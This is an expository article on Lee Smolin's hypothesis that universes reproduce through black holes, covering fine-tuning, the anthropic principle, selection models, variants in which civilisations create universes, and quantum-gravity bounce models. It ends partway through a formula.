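# Cosmological natural selection: Smolin's hypothesis that universes reproduce through black holes

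## Smolin's hypothesis and the problem it was meant to solve

Cosmological natural selection (CNS) is the hypothesis that universes reproduce through black holes. The theoretical physicist Lee Smolin proposed it in 1992. In his picture, each black hole creates a new expanding universe whose physical constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes with constants that favour black holes leave more offspring, so after many generations these universes make up most of the population. Smolin wanted to explain why our universe's constants permit stars, carbon and life, and he wanted an explanation that astronomers could refute.

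### The unexplained numbers

Physicists describe matter and the universe at large with two well-tested theories, the standard model of particle physics and the standard model of cosmology. Both contain parameters that nobody can derive, so physicists have to measure them. Examples are the mass of the electron, the strengths of the forces, and the cosmological constant, which is the energy of empty space that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Smolin counts more than 20 such parameters in particle physics and about 15 in cosmology.

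Small changes in many of these parameters would leave no stars, no chemistry or no life, an observation called fine-tuning. Smolin writes that if the neutron were one percent heavier, or the electron twice as massive, the universe would be nothing but hydrogen gas. *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe* (Gardner and Conlon, 2013) gives a related example. The neutron is about 0.1 percent heavier than the proton, so a free neutron decays into a proton within minutes. If the proton were the heavier one by the same amount, protons would decay into neutrons, hydrogen would be unstable, and ordinary chemistry would not exist.

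It is hard to say how improbable all this makes our universe. In *The Life of the Cosmos* (1997), Smolin puts the odds of a life-friendly universe at 1 in 10<sup>229</sup>. In *Holes in a final theory?*, his review of the book, the cosmologist Bernard Carr could not see where the figure comes from. The puzzle does not depend on such a figure, which would need a rule about which values of the parameters are equally likely, and no accepted theory supplies one.

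For decades physicists hoped that a deeper theory would fix the parameters. Smolin argues that the search has mostly moved away from that goal. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, raises the number of parameters above 100 even in its simplest version. String theory, which tries to unite all the forces with gravity, seems to have between 10<sup>100</sup> and 10<sup>500</sup> versions, each with its own particle physics. If so, something besides consistency must select our parameters.

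### The anthropic principle and Smolin's complaint

The best-known candidate explanation is the anthropic principle. Suppose that parameters vary across many universes, most of which have no stars, no chemistry and therefore no observers. Observers can find themselves only in the exceptions, so they should not be surprised to see parameters that permit observers. Gardner and Conlon compare this with the naturalist Georges Cuvier's view that we never see ill-adapted animals because they could not survive. Darwin described a process that produces adaptation, and Smolin wanted an explanation of that kind for physics.

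Smolin objects that no observation could count against the anthropic principle. He takes the principle to assert that a vast collection of universes exists, cut off from one another, with randomly distributed parameters, and that ours is among the rare cases. Whatever astronomers discover about our universe, some member of so large a collection will have that feature, so no discovery can contradict the collection's existence. An improbable discovery cannot count as statistical evidence against it either, because its defenders have already granted that universes like ours are improbable.

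People credit anthropic reasoning with successes such as the astronomer Fred Hoyle's prediction of a certain energy level in the carbon nucleus. Hoyle reasoned that stars could not make carbon without this level, and experimenters found it. Smolin points out that the prediction needed no premise about life, only the observed fact that the universe is full of carbon and calculations showing that the big bang could not have made it. Had the experimenters not found the level, they would have looked for another source of carbon, and nobody would have questioned whether life requires carbon.

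The physicist Steven Weinberg's argument about the cosmological constant is harder for Smolin to answer. Weinberg observed that a much larger constant would have kept galaxies from forming, and Smolin can again reply that this argument depends on galaxies, not observers. But Weinberg and his collaborators also made a genuine statistical prediction. Assuming that we are typical observers, they derived a probability of 5 or 12 percent, depending on technical assumptions, for a constant as small as ours or smaller. Smolin replies that this result depends too much on which universes one imagines. If the strength of the early ripples in density also varies, the probability drops to about one in ten thousand.

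The anthropic principle is therefore unfalsifiable unless someone adds a rule about which observers we should expect to be, and they must then defend that rule.

Smolin argues that a theory of many universes can be falsifiable if it includes a mechanism that makes the collection far from random, so that almost every universe in it (or almost every one with life) has some property W. W must not already follow from known physics or the existence of life, and a feasible experiment must be able to show that our universe lacks W. *The status of cosmological natural selection* adds that, to explain fine-tuning, the mechanism must be sensitive to the parameters of ordinary matter. Smolin thinks eternal inflation fails this condition. In that rival scenario, rapid expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions, but at energies about 10<sup>15</sup> times the energy in a proton's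 mass, where the exact mass of an electron makes no difference.

CNS too must assume that our universe is typical, since otherwise we can't infer anything about it from a property that almost every universe has. Smolin defends his approach by saying that he takes our universe to be typical of the whole population the theory generates, without weighting universes by their observers.

### Bounces, offspring and small changes

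A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light, and its boundary is called the horizon. Most of the black holes in Smolin's argument come from massive stars that exhaust their fuel and explode as supernovae. If the remnant is light enough, it becomes a neutron star, a ball of extremely dense nuclear matter. Above a certain mass, nothing can support the remnant, and it collapses into a black hole. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that the collapse ends in a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite and spacetime ends. But general relativity leaves out quantum effects, which should matter at such densities.

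Smolin's hypotheses start from there:

1. Quantum effects stop the collapse before a singularity forms and turn it into a new expansion. This is the bounce. The offspring universe lies behind the horizon, out of sight of anyone in the parent universe, and our own big bang was a bounce inside a black hole of an earlier universe.
2. For every set of parameters $p$ there is an average number of black holes, and so of offspring, that a universe with those parameters produces. Call this number $F(p)$, the fitness function.
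3. At each bounce the parameters change at random by a small amount, where "small" means too little to alter $F(p)$ appreciably.

In *The fate of black hole singularities*, Smolin (1994) expects most parameter values to produce a universe that leaves a single descendant, but he estimates that ours contains at least 10<sup>18</sup> black holes.

A toy calculation shows how selection would work. It starts with a billion universes that each leave 10 offspring and one that leaves 1,000. For now, offspring inherit their parent's parameters exactly, and only the newest generation is counted.

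| Generation | Ordinary kind | Prolific kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 |
| 1 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 4 | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 5 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |

After four generations, ordinary universes still outnumber prolific ones by ten to one, but the prolific ones lead by ten to one after five generations and by a thousand to one after six. No universe has died or competed for resources. Differences in the number of offspring are enough to make the prolific kind the majority, provided that offspring resemble their parents.

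The prolific kind's advantage shrinks if inheritance is imperfect. If one in ten of its offspring reverts to the ordinary kind, the prolific line multiplies by 900 in each generation instead of 1,000, and it ends up as about nine tenths of the population. If 99 in 100 revert, the line multiplies by only 10, no faster than the ordinary kind. In the extreme case, where each new universe's parameters are independent of its parent's, about one universe in a billion is prolific in every generation, however many offspring the prolific ones leave.

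Very small changes in the parameters allow the typical number of black holes per universe to increase over generations. Some offspring of a universe with 1,000 black holes will have parameters that yield 1,010, and their descendants will in turn come to dominate the population. The population moves toward the nearest local maximum of the fitness function and stays near it.

Gardner and Conlon express both effects with an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for biology. Let $b_i$ be the number of black holes in universe $i$, $\bar b$ the average over all universes, and $c_i$ the value of some inherited characteristic. From one generation to the next, the average of the characteristic changes by

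$$\Delta \bar c = \mathrm{cov}\left(\frac{b_i}{\bar b},\, c_i\right) + \mathrm{E}\left(\frac{b_i}{\bar b}\,\Delta c_i\right)$$

The covariance measures selection and is positive when universes with more of the characteristic make more black holes. The expectation measures errors of inheritance, where $\Delta c_i$ is the average difference between universe $i$ and its offspring. In the toy example, the characteristic can be the number of black holes, which averages 100 in generation 4. Selection adds 810 and the expectation is zero because inheritance is perfect, so generation 5 averages 910. If all the offspring had drawn their parameters at random, errors of inheritance would have contributed −900, and the average would have dropped to 10.

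### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypotheses are right, a typical universe has parameters close to a peak of the fitness function. Smolin's central prediction, the local-maximum prediction, is therefore that almost no small change in our universe's parameters would increase the number of black holes.

The prediction is local because selection by small steps finds a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. *The Life of the Cosmos* and the papers around it make no claim about distant regions of parameter space, so describing a very different universe with more black holes does not refute CNS. *Extending cosmological natural selection* considers the stronger assumption that the population starts with every combination of parameters. That population would eventually consist mainly of universes that produce the most black holes possible. Smolin does not make this assumption, given that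 nobody has mapped the space of theories.

The qualifier "almost every" is also needed because random changes keep scattering the population, so a typical universe sits near the summit and not exactly on it. A sufficiently tiny step towards the summit would then produce slightly more black holes. The prediction is meaningful only for changes larger than that scatter but too small to reach another hill. Parameters with no effect on black holes can vary freely, which is why Smolin allows for changes that make no difference. Smolin has also stated a stricter version, in which the first significant change in the number of black holes must be a decrease, whichever direction the parameters move. A single clear counterexample would refute that version, but a defender of the looser one could treat it as a rare exception.

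### Why black holes would need carbon

Smolin uses astrophysics to explain why a universe that produces many black holes should also contain the materials of life. Most black holes in our universe come from massive stars, and he argues that carbon and oxygen are needed to form massive stars in large numbers.

Stars form in giant molecular clouds, which are cold masses of gas and dust. Smolin's *Cosmology as a problem in critical phenomena* gives their mass as about a million solar masses each. Warm gas resists collapse, so the clouds have to lose heat. Carbon monoxide does most of the cooling by radiating energy away. Dust grains of carbon and ice shade the interior from the ultraviolet light of nearby stars, which would otherwise reheat it. Even at 5 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, the densest parts of a cloud apparently need a push before they form massive stars, and shock waves from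 earlier massive stars and supernovae provide it. A star of more than about eight solar masses explodes about ten million years after it forms, close to the clouds it came from, so one generation of massive stars triggers the next.

Smolin's 1994 paper includes a simple model of this chain. Suppose that $A$ stars form each year without any trigger, that each supernova sets off the birth of $B$ more, and that a fraction $f$ of all new stars end as supernovae. A steady rate of star formation $R$ must then satisfy $R = A + BfR$, which gives

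$$R = \frac{A}{1 - Bf}$$

If $Bf$ is 0.9, the rate is ten times what it would be without supernovae. If each supernova then triggered half as many births, the rate would fall to less than a fifth of that. The energy of a supernova depends on the weak force, which governs how neutrinos, very light particles that hardly interact with matter, behave in the collapsing star. They must interact weakly enough to escape from the core and strongly enough to blow off the outer layers. A parameter of particle physics would therefore control how many stars a galaxy makes.

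The argument has two weaknesses. Without supernova explosions, more of each massive star would fall inwards, and a larger share of massive stars would become black holes. Smolin grants this but replies that far fewer massive stars would form, which he calls plausible but does not claim to have proved. The same paper describes feedback in the gas of galaxies that may hold star formation near its critical rate. If such feedback adjusts $B$ by itself, the steady rate we observe is weaker evidence that the weak force has a special value.

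By considerations of this sort Smolin arrives at a list of changes that would reduce the number of black holes:

- reversing the sign of the mass difference between neutron and proton;
- increasing that difference slightly, which makes helium and carbon unstable;
- roughly doubling the mass of the electron, with the same result;
- raising the mass of the neutrino to about that of the electron, again with the same result;
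- strengthening the electromagnetic force slightly, which makes all nuclei unstable;
- weakening the strong force, which binds nuclei together, slightly, which also makes all nuclei unstable;
- strengthening or weakening the weak force by a factor of order one, which saps supernovae of energy and, in one direction, fills the universe with helium.

Some of these changes are not very small. A neutrino as heavy as an electron would be more than a hundred thousand times heavier than any real one. On the list, a slight weakening of the strong force destroys all nuclei, but according to the 1994 paper, the force could lose up to half its strength before nuclei as heavy as carbon became unstable. This is consistent with the stricter wording of the prediction, which concerns the first change that makes a significant difference, however large that change is. But it means that our parameters are not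 all at a sharp peak.

Smolin acknowledges a more serious limitation. CNS would explain the parameters on this list, he writes, but "explanation is different from prediction." Life as we know it also needs carbon, oxygen and long-lived stars. We could not have found ourselves in a universe without them, whether or not universes reproduce, so their presence cannot favour CNS over the anthropic principle. Testing the hypothesis requires a parameter that affects the number of black holes but not life. Smolin's main candidate is the mass of the strange quark, a particle absent from ordinary atoms. This mass may help set the upper mass limit of neutron stars.

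### From Wheeler's bounces to evolving laws

Most of the ideas behind the hypothesis predate 1992. In the 1960s John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt, pioneers of quantum gravity, conjectured that quantum effects would turn a collapse into a new expansion, and Smolin first heard the idea from DeWitt in 1980. Smolin (2012) recounts in *A perspective on the landscape problem* that Wheeler also suggested that the laws of physics, or at least their parameters, were "reprocessed" at each bounce. But Wheeler had in mind a random reshuffling, which destroys inheritance, as in the extreme case of the toy example. Smolin made the changes small, which allowed selection to act over a succession of universes.

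A problem in string theory partly motivated Smolin. In 1986 Andrew Strominger found that the theory had vast numbers of solutions and wrote that "all predictive power seems to have been lost." Smolin looked for a field that had already explained how improbable values come about, and found only biology. His first paper on the idea, *Did the Universe Evolve?*, appeared in *Classical and Quantum Gravity* in 1992. In the 1994 paper, he looked for parameter changes that would refute the prediction, and *The Life of the Cosmos* brought the idea to a general audience in 1997. Smolin took the word "landscape" from the fitness landscapes of evolutionary theory, and string theorists now use it for the collection of solutions to their theory.

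The book divided its readers. Carr recalls that when he presented the proposal in a talk, a distinguished colleague left the room in a rage. Carr thought it intriguing and testable, but just as metaphysical as the anthropic principle because it also relies on universes that nobody can observe directly. He also asked why the constants should change when a universe is born. Smolin answered that biologists had accepted natural selection long before anyone understood mutation. The comparison is fair up to a point, but nobody can directly observe whether universes resemble their parents, as Darwin's contemporaries could with living things.

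Over the following years CNS became part of a wider philosophical programme. Smolin came to argue that we can explain why our laws hold only if they evolved. He reasons that logic does not single out our laws, so the explanation must be historical. He found the same idea in the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that only evolution could account for the laws of nature. In *Unification of the state with the dynamical law*, Smolin (2012) sketches a different mechanism, in which the distinction between a law and the state it acts on is only approximate and breaks down over cosmological times. In *Temporal naturalism*, Smolin (2013) defends the general view, developed with the philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger, that time is real and that laws change within it. CNS appears there as one of two examples of how this view could have testable consequences, but the view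 does not depend on black holes playing any part in how laws evolve.

Others have built on the original hypothesis. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) combines it with a scenario in which dark matter triggers the collapse of stars. Several authors have proposed that intelligent beings might make black holes on purpose. In *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*, Smolin (2014) called one such proposal elegant, but wanted to wait until the few predictions of CNS itself had passed their tests.

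## Variants in which intelligent beings make the universes

In Smolin's scheme, life is a by-product of selection for black holes. As the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas noted in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* (1998), a universe gains no offspring by containing life, even if life and black holes need exactly the same conditions. In other versions, intelligent beings help universes reproduce. Louis Crane proposed that they make new universes by accident while trying to generate power, and Edward Harrison proposed that they do so on purpose.

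### Black holes as power stations

Crane, a mathematician, read *The Life of the Cosmos* before it was published and responded with *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* (1994). He adopts Smolin's hypotheses and adds the conjecture that successful industrial civilisations will eventually make black holes. Scientists would want a few for experiments, but Crane thinks the main motive would be energy. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes radiate their mass away, and that small ones do so fastest. A civilisation that kept feeding matter to a very small black hole could turn all of that matter into energy, whereas nuclear reactions convert less than one percent. Crane expects civilisations to have no alternative once the universe's hydrogen runs out.

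If black holes bounce, those that civilisations make for power will produce new universes, even if nobody intends it. Universes whose parameters favour successful civilisations then have extra offspring, and Crane argues that after enough generations almost all universes will contain intelligence. He called this the meduso-anthropic principle, after the medusa stage of the jellyfish. Medusae produce polyps, which produce medusae, and civilisations and universes would produce each other in a similar way.

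Crane also suggests that selection would have made history improbably lucky. He asks why the Earth has so much fossil fuel, and why physicists did not discover the atom bomb a few years earlier. That suggestion does not follow from his premises, because offspring universes inherit parameters. A few dozen numbers may make coal possible, but they can hardly determine the date of a discovery on one planet.

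Crane and Westmoreland (2009), in *Are Black Hole Starships Possible?*, worked out which black holes would be useful. A small one is powerful but short-lived, while a large one lasts but gives too little power for its mass. They found a workable range in between, with radii far smaller than an atomic nucleus:

| Radius (10<sup>−18</sup> m) | Mass (million tonnes) | Power (10<sup>15</sup> watts) | Lifetime if unfed (years) |
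|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 160 | 3.5 |
| 2.7 | 1.8 | 17 | about 100 |
| 5.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | about 1,000 |

To make a small black hole, they would focus a spherical burst of gamma rays from a laser containing about a billion tonnes of active material. A solar panel a few hundred kilometres wide, orbiting close to the Sun, could collect the energy needed in a year. They do not know whether matter could be fed into a black hole that small.

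Crane and Westmoreland accept that the meduso-anthropic principle would be false if artificial black holes were impossible or useless. *No black holes from light* (Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence against them. It calculates that when light is concentrated in a small sphere, the electric field becomes strong enough to create pairs of electrons and positrons long before a horizon could form, and these particles carry the energy away. The paper concludes that light cannot form black holes with radii between 10<sup>−29</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> metres, a range that includes every black hole in the table.

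The result does not quite rule out Crane's laser, because the calculation assumes a steady inflow that lasts much longer than light takes to cross the sphere, whereas Crane would fire a single pulse. To fit inside its own horizon, a pulse with the energy equivalent of 1.8 million tonnes would have to arrive within about 10<sup>−26</sup> seconds. Its power would be roughly 10<sup>52</sup> watts, just beyond the range in which the approximation holds. This is about a hundred billion times the output of the brightest quasars, so the engineering prospects are no better. The result concerns only light, so it does not apply to the second method in Crane's paper, in which long cylinders of ordinary matter collide at nearly the speed of light.

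### How many black holes would civilisations have to make?

Suppose that stars make 10<sup>18</sup> black holes in a universe like ours, and that each of its 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies holds one civilisation. To match the stars, each civilisation must make

$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{11}} = 10^{7}$$

black holes. At 1.8 million tonnes apiece, ten million of them would take as much energy as the Sun emits in seven weeks, ignoring losses. A civilisation that made them routinely might reach that number, but one that made a few as experiments would not come close.

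The numbers of black holes and galaxies are rough astronomical estimates, and the number of civilisations is a guess. If only one galaxy in a million has a civilisation, each civilisation must make 10<sup>13</sup> black holes. The calculation also assumes that a tiny black hole leaves as many offspring as a stellar one. Vaas cites a suggestion by the physicists Claude Barrabès and Valeri Frolov that a black hole may produce many universes, with heavier black holes producing more. If the number were proportional to mass, and a typical stellar black hole weighed ten solar masses, each civilisation would have to put 100 million solar masses into black holes, assuming one civilisation per galaxy.

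Energy may not be a strong enough motive for making millions of black holes either. In a commentary in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), the philosopher Clément Vidal considers a black hole that converts matter into energy with perfect efficiency, and observes that its owners would not need to make more. Crane and Westmoreland point out that capturing existing black holes would add no offspring universes.

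Civilisations need not make as many black holes as stars do. Crane argues that even a few experimental black holes per civilisation would be enough, given sufficient generations. This is right in principle, but it requires extraordinarily faithful inheritance. If each civilisation makes one black hole, its universe has one part in ten million more offspring than a similar universe without civilisations. Universes with civilisations would then need about seven million generations to double in number relative to those without. If more than about one in ten million of their offspring lost the capacity for civilisation, the advantage would vanish. A change of parameters that raised the stars' output of black holes by one part in a million would add more offspring than all the civilisations together.

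Crane's addition also weakens Smolin's central test, because the fitness function now has two parts:

$$F(p) = F_{\text{stars}}(p) + F_{\text{civilisations}}(p)$$

If someone found a small change in our universe's parameters that would clearly increase the number of stellar black holes, it would count against CNS. A defender of Crane's variant could reply that the same change would leave fewer civilisations to make black holes. Nobody can calculate how many black holes civilisations would make, so nobody could check this reply.

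### Universes made on purpose

Harrison, a cosmologist at the University of Massachusetts, published his version in 1995 in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*. Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) suggests that Harrison had probably not seen Crane's paper, since he does not cite it. Harrison discards more of Smolin's scheme than Crane does. In the passages that Smithsonian Magazine's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes* quotes from the paper, only intelligent life creates universes, and universes unfit for habitation "cannot reproduce". Parameters may change at random from parent to offspring, or the makers may programme the changes, as in genetic engineering.

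Harrison offers three motives for making a universe: it is the only way to prove that one knows how, the new universe might be more hospitable than the makers' own, and they might be able to move into it. Later, in an interview for Chown's *Radical science*, he added that advanced children might make universes as ours make plasticine figures. Vaas regards the makers' unknown intentions as a shortcoming of such explanations, though not a refutation. Selection reduces this problem because it requires only that some civilisations make universes, for whatever reason, and that the offspring resemble the parent.

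Harrison also used his hypothesis to explain why people can understand nature, which Einstein had found deeply puzzling. He reasoned that the makers of our universe had minds basically like ours but far more advanced. They must have understood their own universe well enough to make another, and they made ours like it. Paul Sorensen proposed a similar idea in a letter to Physics Today (2014). Smolin treated the point about comprehensibility as the new element, although Harrison had made it two decades earlier.

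Harrison's argument does not need the makers to resemble us. If only inhabitants make universes, then universes whose laws nobody can work out leave no offspring, and comprehensible ones become the most common. But this explains only why inhabitants can understand enough to make a universe, and that understanding might be just a recipe found by trial and error. A rival explanation is that nature has regularities that any evolved brain can exploit, and Harrison's argument gives no way to distinguish between the two explanations.

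Chown reports Harrison's estimate that a universe with ten billion galaxies and one universe-making civilisation in each would have ten billion offspring. If stellar black holes also produce universes, as Smolin supposes, they produce a hundred million times as many, so civilisations would add little to the total. Alan Guth, one of the inventors of inflationary cosmology, raised a similar objection in a 1997 book quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Lab universes creating infinite suffering*. He saw no chance that laboratories could compete with eternal inflation, which could multiply the number of universes in as little as 10<sup>−37</sup> seconds, while an advanced civilisation takes billions of years to develop.

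### Growing a universe from a seed

Harrison's confidence that someone could make a universe came from Guth's work. In many models of inflation, a false vacuum, which is a state of space with an enormous energy density that it cannot quickly lose, drives the expansion. Its gravity is repulsive, and its density stays the same as it expands, so a tiny seed can grow into a universe. *Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory* gives a seed mass of about 10 kilograms, if the energies are about 10<sup>14</sup> times the energy in a proton's mass.

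The new universe would not displace ours. In Edge's *A Universe in Your Backyard*, Guth explains that a large enough patch of false vacuum would form a wormhole, a tunnel in spacetime, and slip through it. The patch would then create its own space as it expanded, while from our side it would look like a small black hole. Once the black hole evaporated, the connection would be gone.

Edward Farhi and Guth found the difficulty in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987). They proved that any spherical bubble of false vacuum that grows beyond a critical size, in otherwise nearly empty space, must have emerged from a singularity. The proof assumes the null energy condition,

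$$T_{\mu\nu}k^{\mu}k^{\nu} \ge 0$$

where $T_{\mu\nu}$ describes the density, pressure and flow of energy and $k$ is the direction of any light ray. Almost all theories of matter satisfy it as long as one ignores quantum effects. It means that matter can focus light rays but cannot spread them apart.

In a bubble large enough to inflate, space expands so fast that even light aimed inwards spreads out. Those rays converge when traced backwards in time, and gravity can only focus them further. A theorem by Roger Penrose then implies that spacetime must have had an edge, or singularity, in the past. An experimenter would therefore have to begin with a singularity, and nobody knows how to make one from which a universe could emerge. Farhi and Guth found a condition under which a non-spherical bubble could avoid the singularity, but they did not know whether any bubble could meet it.

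A smaller bubble needs no singularity, but it expands to a maximum size and collapses. In *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory by quantum tunneling?* (1990), Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven explored whether such a bubble could avoid collapse. Quantum particles sometimes cross barriers that they lack the energy to climb. A small bubble might similarly jump to a larger size with the same mass, beyond the point of collapse, and then inflate. They tried to calculate the probability of this jump by two methods, and found flaws in one of them.

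Later work made tunnelling look harder. According to *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, a small bubble collapses so soon after it forms that it has almost no chance to tunnel. *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* adds that slight irregularities grow as the bubble expands, so a bubble that starts small enough loses its spherical shape before it can tunnel. However, *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes* (2026) still describes tunnelling as a possible route.

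None of this affects Crane's proposal, which relies on Smolin's bounce rather than a false vacuum, but it does affect Harrison's third motive. *The Generalized Second Law implies a Quantum Singularity Theorem* (2010) points out that Penrose's theorem also rules out traversable wormholes, under the same kind of energy condition. The makers could not move into their universe or, once the connection closed, see how it had turned out. If seeds can form at all, they may also arise spontaneously, without makers, a possibility that Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman discuss in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (2018).

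### Who made the makers?

In *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), Vaas raises as a major objection that intelligent makers who set our universe's parameters would themselves have needed a universe that permitted intelligence. Either earlier makers designed that universe, and so on without end, or it arose without design, which leaves unexplained why its parameters permitted intelligence. Vaas adds that design explains something complex by something even more complex, the makers themselves. He does not think these arguments refute the idea, but he concludes that it cannot be the ultimate explanation and that its defenders should not offer it as one. He thinks their case would be much stronger if we could make a universe ourselves.

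Harrison suggested two ways the process could have started. God may have made the first universe, after which superior beings took over, or there may have been a large initial collection of universes with random laws, one of which happened to permit intelligence. The second suggestion ends the regress of makers, but it uses the anthropic principle to explain the first universe that permitted intelligence, which is the step that most needs explaining. Universe-making then explains only why inhabited universes became common. When asked where the collection came from, Harrison suggested that it might be the botched work of a sorcerer's apprentice in another universe, which starts the regress again.

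Selection cannot favour universe-making until someone makes universes, so every variant needs another process to produce the first civilisation. In Crane's variant, universes first reproduce through black holes formed from stars. If Smolin is right about carbon and star formation, selection for these black holes supplies the materials of life before any civilisation exists. Crane's variant therefore avoids the regress, but it depends on the whole of CNS.

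Vaas once suggested testing for deliberate creation by looking for a greeting from the makers in the exact values of the parameters, or in a number such as pi. No maker could have put a message in pi, because its value follows from geometry. A legible message in the parameters would be striking evidence of deliberate creation, but its absence would be only weak evidence against it, because makers might not leave a message.

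### Life as the reproductive system

James Gardner, an amateur cosmologist (not the Gardner of Gardner and Conlon), developed the idea at greatest length, in the article "The selfish biocosm" (2000) and the book *Biocosm* (2003). The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a self-reproducing machine needs, among other parts, a controller and a device that copies its blueprint. Gardner proposed that the laws and constants of physics are the blueprint, and that highly evolved life will eventually act as the controller and copier. His proposal addresses CNS's lack of a worked-out mechanism of inheritance, but it relies on the abilities of beings about whom nobody knows anything.

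Gardner looked for ways to test the hypothesis. One, in a 2001 paper, is the emergence of intelligence. If the universe reproduces through intelligence, then intelligence should arise readily and not by a fluke. Finding it elsewhere would support the hypothesis, and evidence that it is extremely rare would count against it. In a 2002 paper, he asked whether the universe in its final state could support enough computation. In *The Physical Constants as Biosignature* (2004), he presented the life-friendly constants as a successful retrodiction, meaning that the hypothesis yields a fact already known. This is the weakest of the three tests, because he devised the hypothesis to explain that fact and the anthropic principle also accounts for it.

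The evolutionary psychologist Michael Price argues that cosmic selection is more likely to have produced intelligent life as an adaptation than black holes, a view described in Brunel University London's *Is life more likely than black holes to be an adaptation*. Biologists recognise adaptations by improbable complexity that serves a function, and organisms have far more of it than black holes do. But natural selection on Earth already explains that complexity. Cosmic selection would only have to explain the parameters that allow evolution to happen, and those may be by-products, as Smolin thinks. Nor has anyone seen life make a universe, which is its supposed function. In an article for ProSocial World, Price grants that scientists have no way to test the idea conclusively.

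### Stars first, technology later

In the novelist Julian Gough's account, early universes reproduced through huge black holes that formed directly from gas, their descendants evolved stars and made many more black holes, and the latest generations evolved life that makes small ones with technology. Gough's predictions about early galaxies drew attention when the James Webb Space Telescope began operating. In *Earth's Organisms Developed Via Evolution*, Stark-Elster (2026) credits an online post and a 2022 discovery by the telescope with reviving interest in cosmic evolution.

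Each stage of the sequence must add enough offspring to affect selection, but selection does not have to favor a stage for leading to intelligence later. Going from one giant black hole per galaxy to ten million stellar ones would greatly increase the number of offspring. Technology would then have to add at least another ten million per galaxy to double the total. Gough argues in his online book, The Egg and the Rock, that evolution also explains why most of the universe is hostile to life while small regions such as the Earth are hospitable. The anthropic principle predicts that observers would see much the same thing, because they would find themselves in the hospitable regions however rare these were.

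In *The universe is fine-tuned for technology, not just life* (2026), the physicist and technology developer Jeff Shainline says he thinks our universe's parameters are probably not at a peak for making black holes from stars. He proposes that selection first favoured stars and then life, because intelligent beings could make far more black holes than stars do. If so, the parameters should also favour advanced technology. Shainline looks for evidence of this because the anthropic principle would not explain it, since observers can exist without advanced technology.

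This meets Smolin's requirement that a test concern a property that reproduction requires and observers do not. In an earlier paper, from 2020, Shainline named silicon electronics, superconductors and the cooling properties of liquid helium as candidates, and proposed computing how far the parameters could change before these stopped working. If they work only within a much narrower range than stars and life do, the fact that our universe falls within that range would need explaining. If they work wherever chemistry does, the argument fails, which is quite possible because the electron's mass and charge govern both. Even if the range is narrow, we picked these materials because they work in our universe, and the inhabitants of another universe would have picked others, so the calculation would have to cover every technology capable of making a black hole.

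## Do black holes produce universes that resemble their parents?

CNS and Crane's variant both assume that the collapse inside a black hole turns into a new universe, and that the new universe has nearly the same parameters as the old one. Both assumptions are about places that nobody can observe, and critics have attacked both. Critics have also asked whether black holes would matter much if universes have a faster way to reproduce, and what exactly Smolin is counting.

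### Evidence for the bounce

The best-developed case for a bounce comes from loop quantum gravity, which Smolin helped invent. In this theory, areas and volumes come in discrete amounts, and there is a smallest possible area. At extreme densities, this produces a repulsion that opposes further collapse. In 2004 Smolin cited calculations in which a contracting universe bounces and expands again, which would mean that something preceded our big bang. He had no equally reliable results for black holes, but he thought calculations might settle the question within a year.

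Physicists have since made many such calculations without settling the question. *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026) describes a common approach, which treats the inside of a non-rotating black hole as a small universe and adds corrections that depend on the minimum area. A surface then replaces the singularity, with something like a white hole, which matter can leave but not enter, beyond it. The curvature at the surface stays below a limit that is the same for black holes of every mass. Fazzini (2025), in *Effective LQG-inspired dynamics of a thin shell*, followed a collapsing shell of matter in a related model and found that the shell bounces, expands and emerges from a white-hole region.

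CNS depends on where the white hole leads. In the "Planck star" scenario, which *Quantum Tunneling of Primordial Black Holes to White Holes* (2026) uses, it leads back to the universe that the matter came from. The black hole is stable only temporarily, and after a delay it becomes a white hole and releases the matter and information that fell in. In *Dynamical model for black hole to white hole transitions*, Hergott, Husain and Rastgoo (2025) constructed a spacetime in which the black hole and the white hole both exist only for a time, though they offer it as a possible description and did not derive it from a theory of quantum gravity. If real black holes return their matter in this way, they produce no new universes, and CNS is false even though the bounce occurs.

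Bueno, Cano and colleagues (2025), in *Regular black holes from Oppenheimer-Snyder collapse*, come closer to what Smolin needs. They add an infinite series of corrections to Einstein's equations and calculate the collapse of a star made of pressureless dust. The star shrinks to a minimum size, bounces, and comes out through a white hole in a different universe. But the calculation works only in five or more dimensions, and the singularity returns if the series stops after finitely many terms. Also, only the star comes out, and it grows back to its original size and then collapses again. For CNS to work, something like inflation would have to follow the bounce and turn one star's worth of matter into a universe full of galaxies. Bueno and colleagues think no existing theory of quantum gravity can yet predict how a collapse ends.

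A recent theorem shows why smooth models are weak evidence. Kumar (2026), in *Entropy Obstruction to Closed Semiclassical Bounces*, considers a contracting universe that is finite but has no edge, and divides it into two regions, $B$ and $C$. Roughly, the theorem applies when

$$H(B|C) > \frac{A}{4G\hbar}$$

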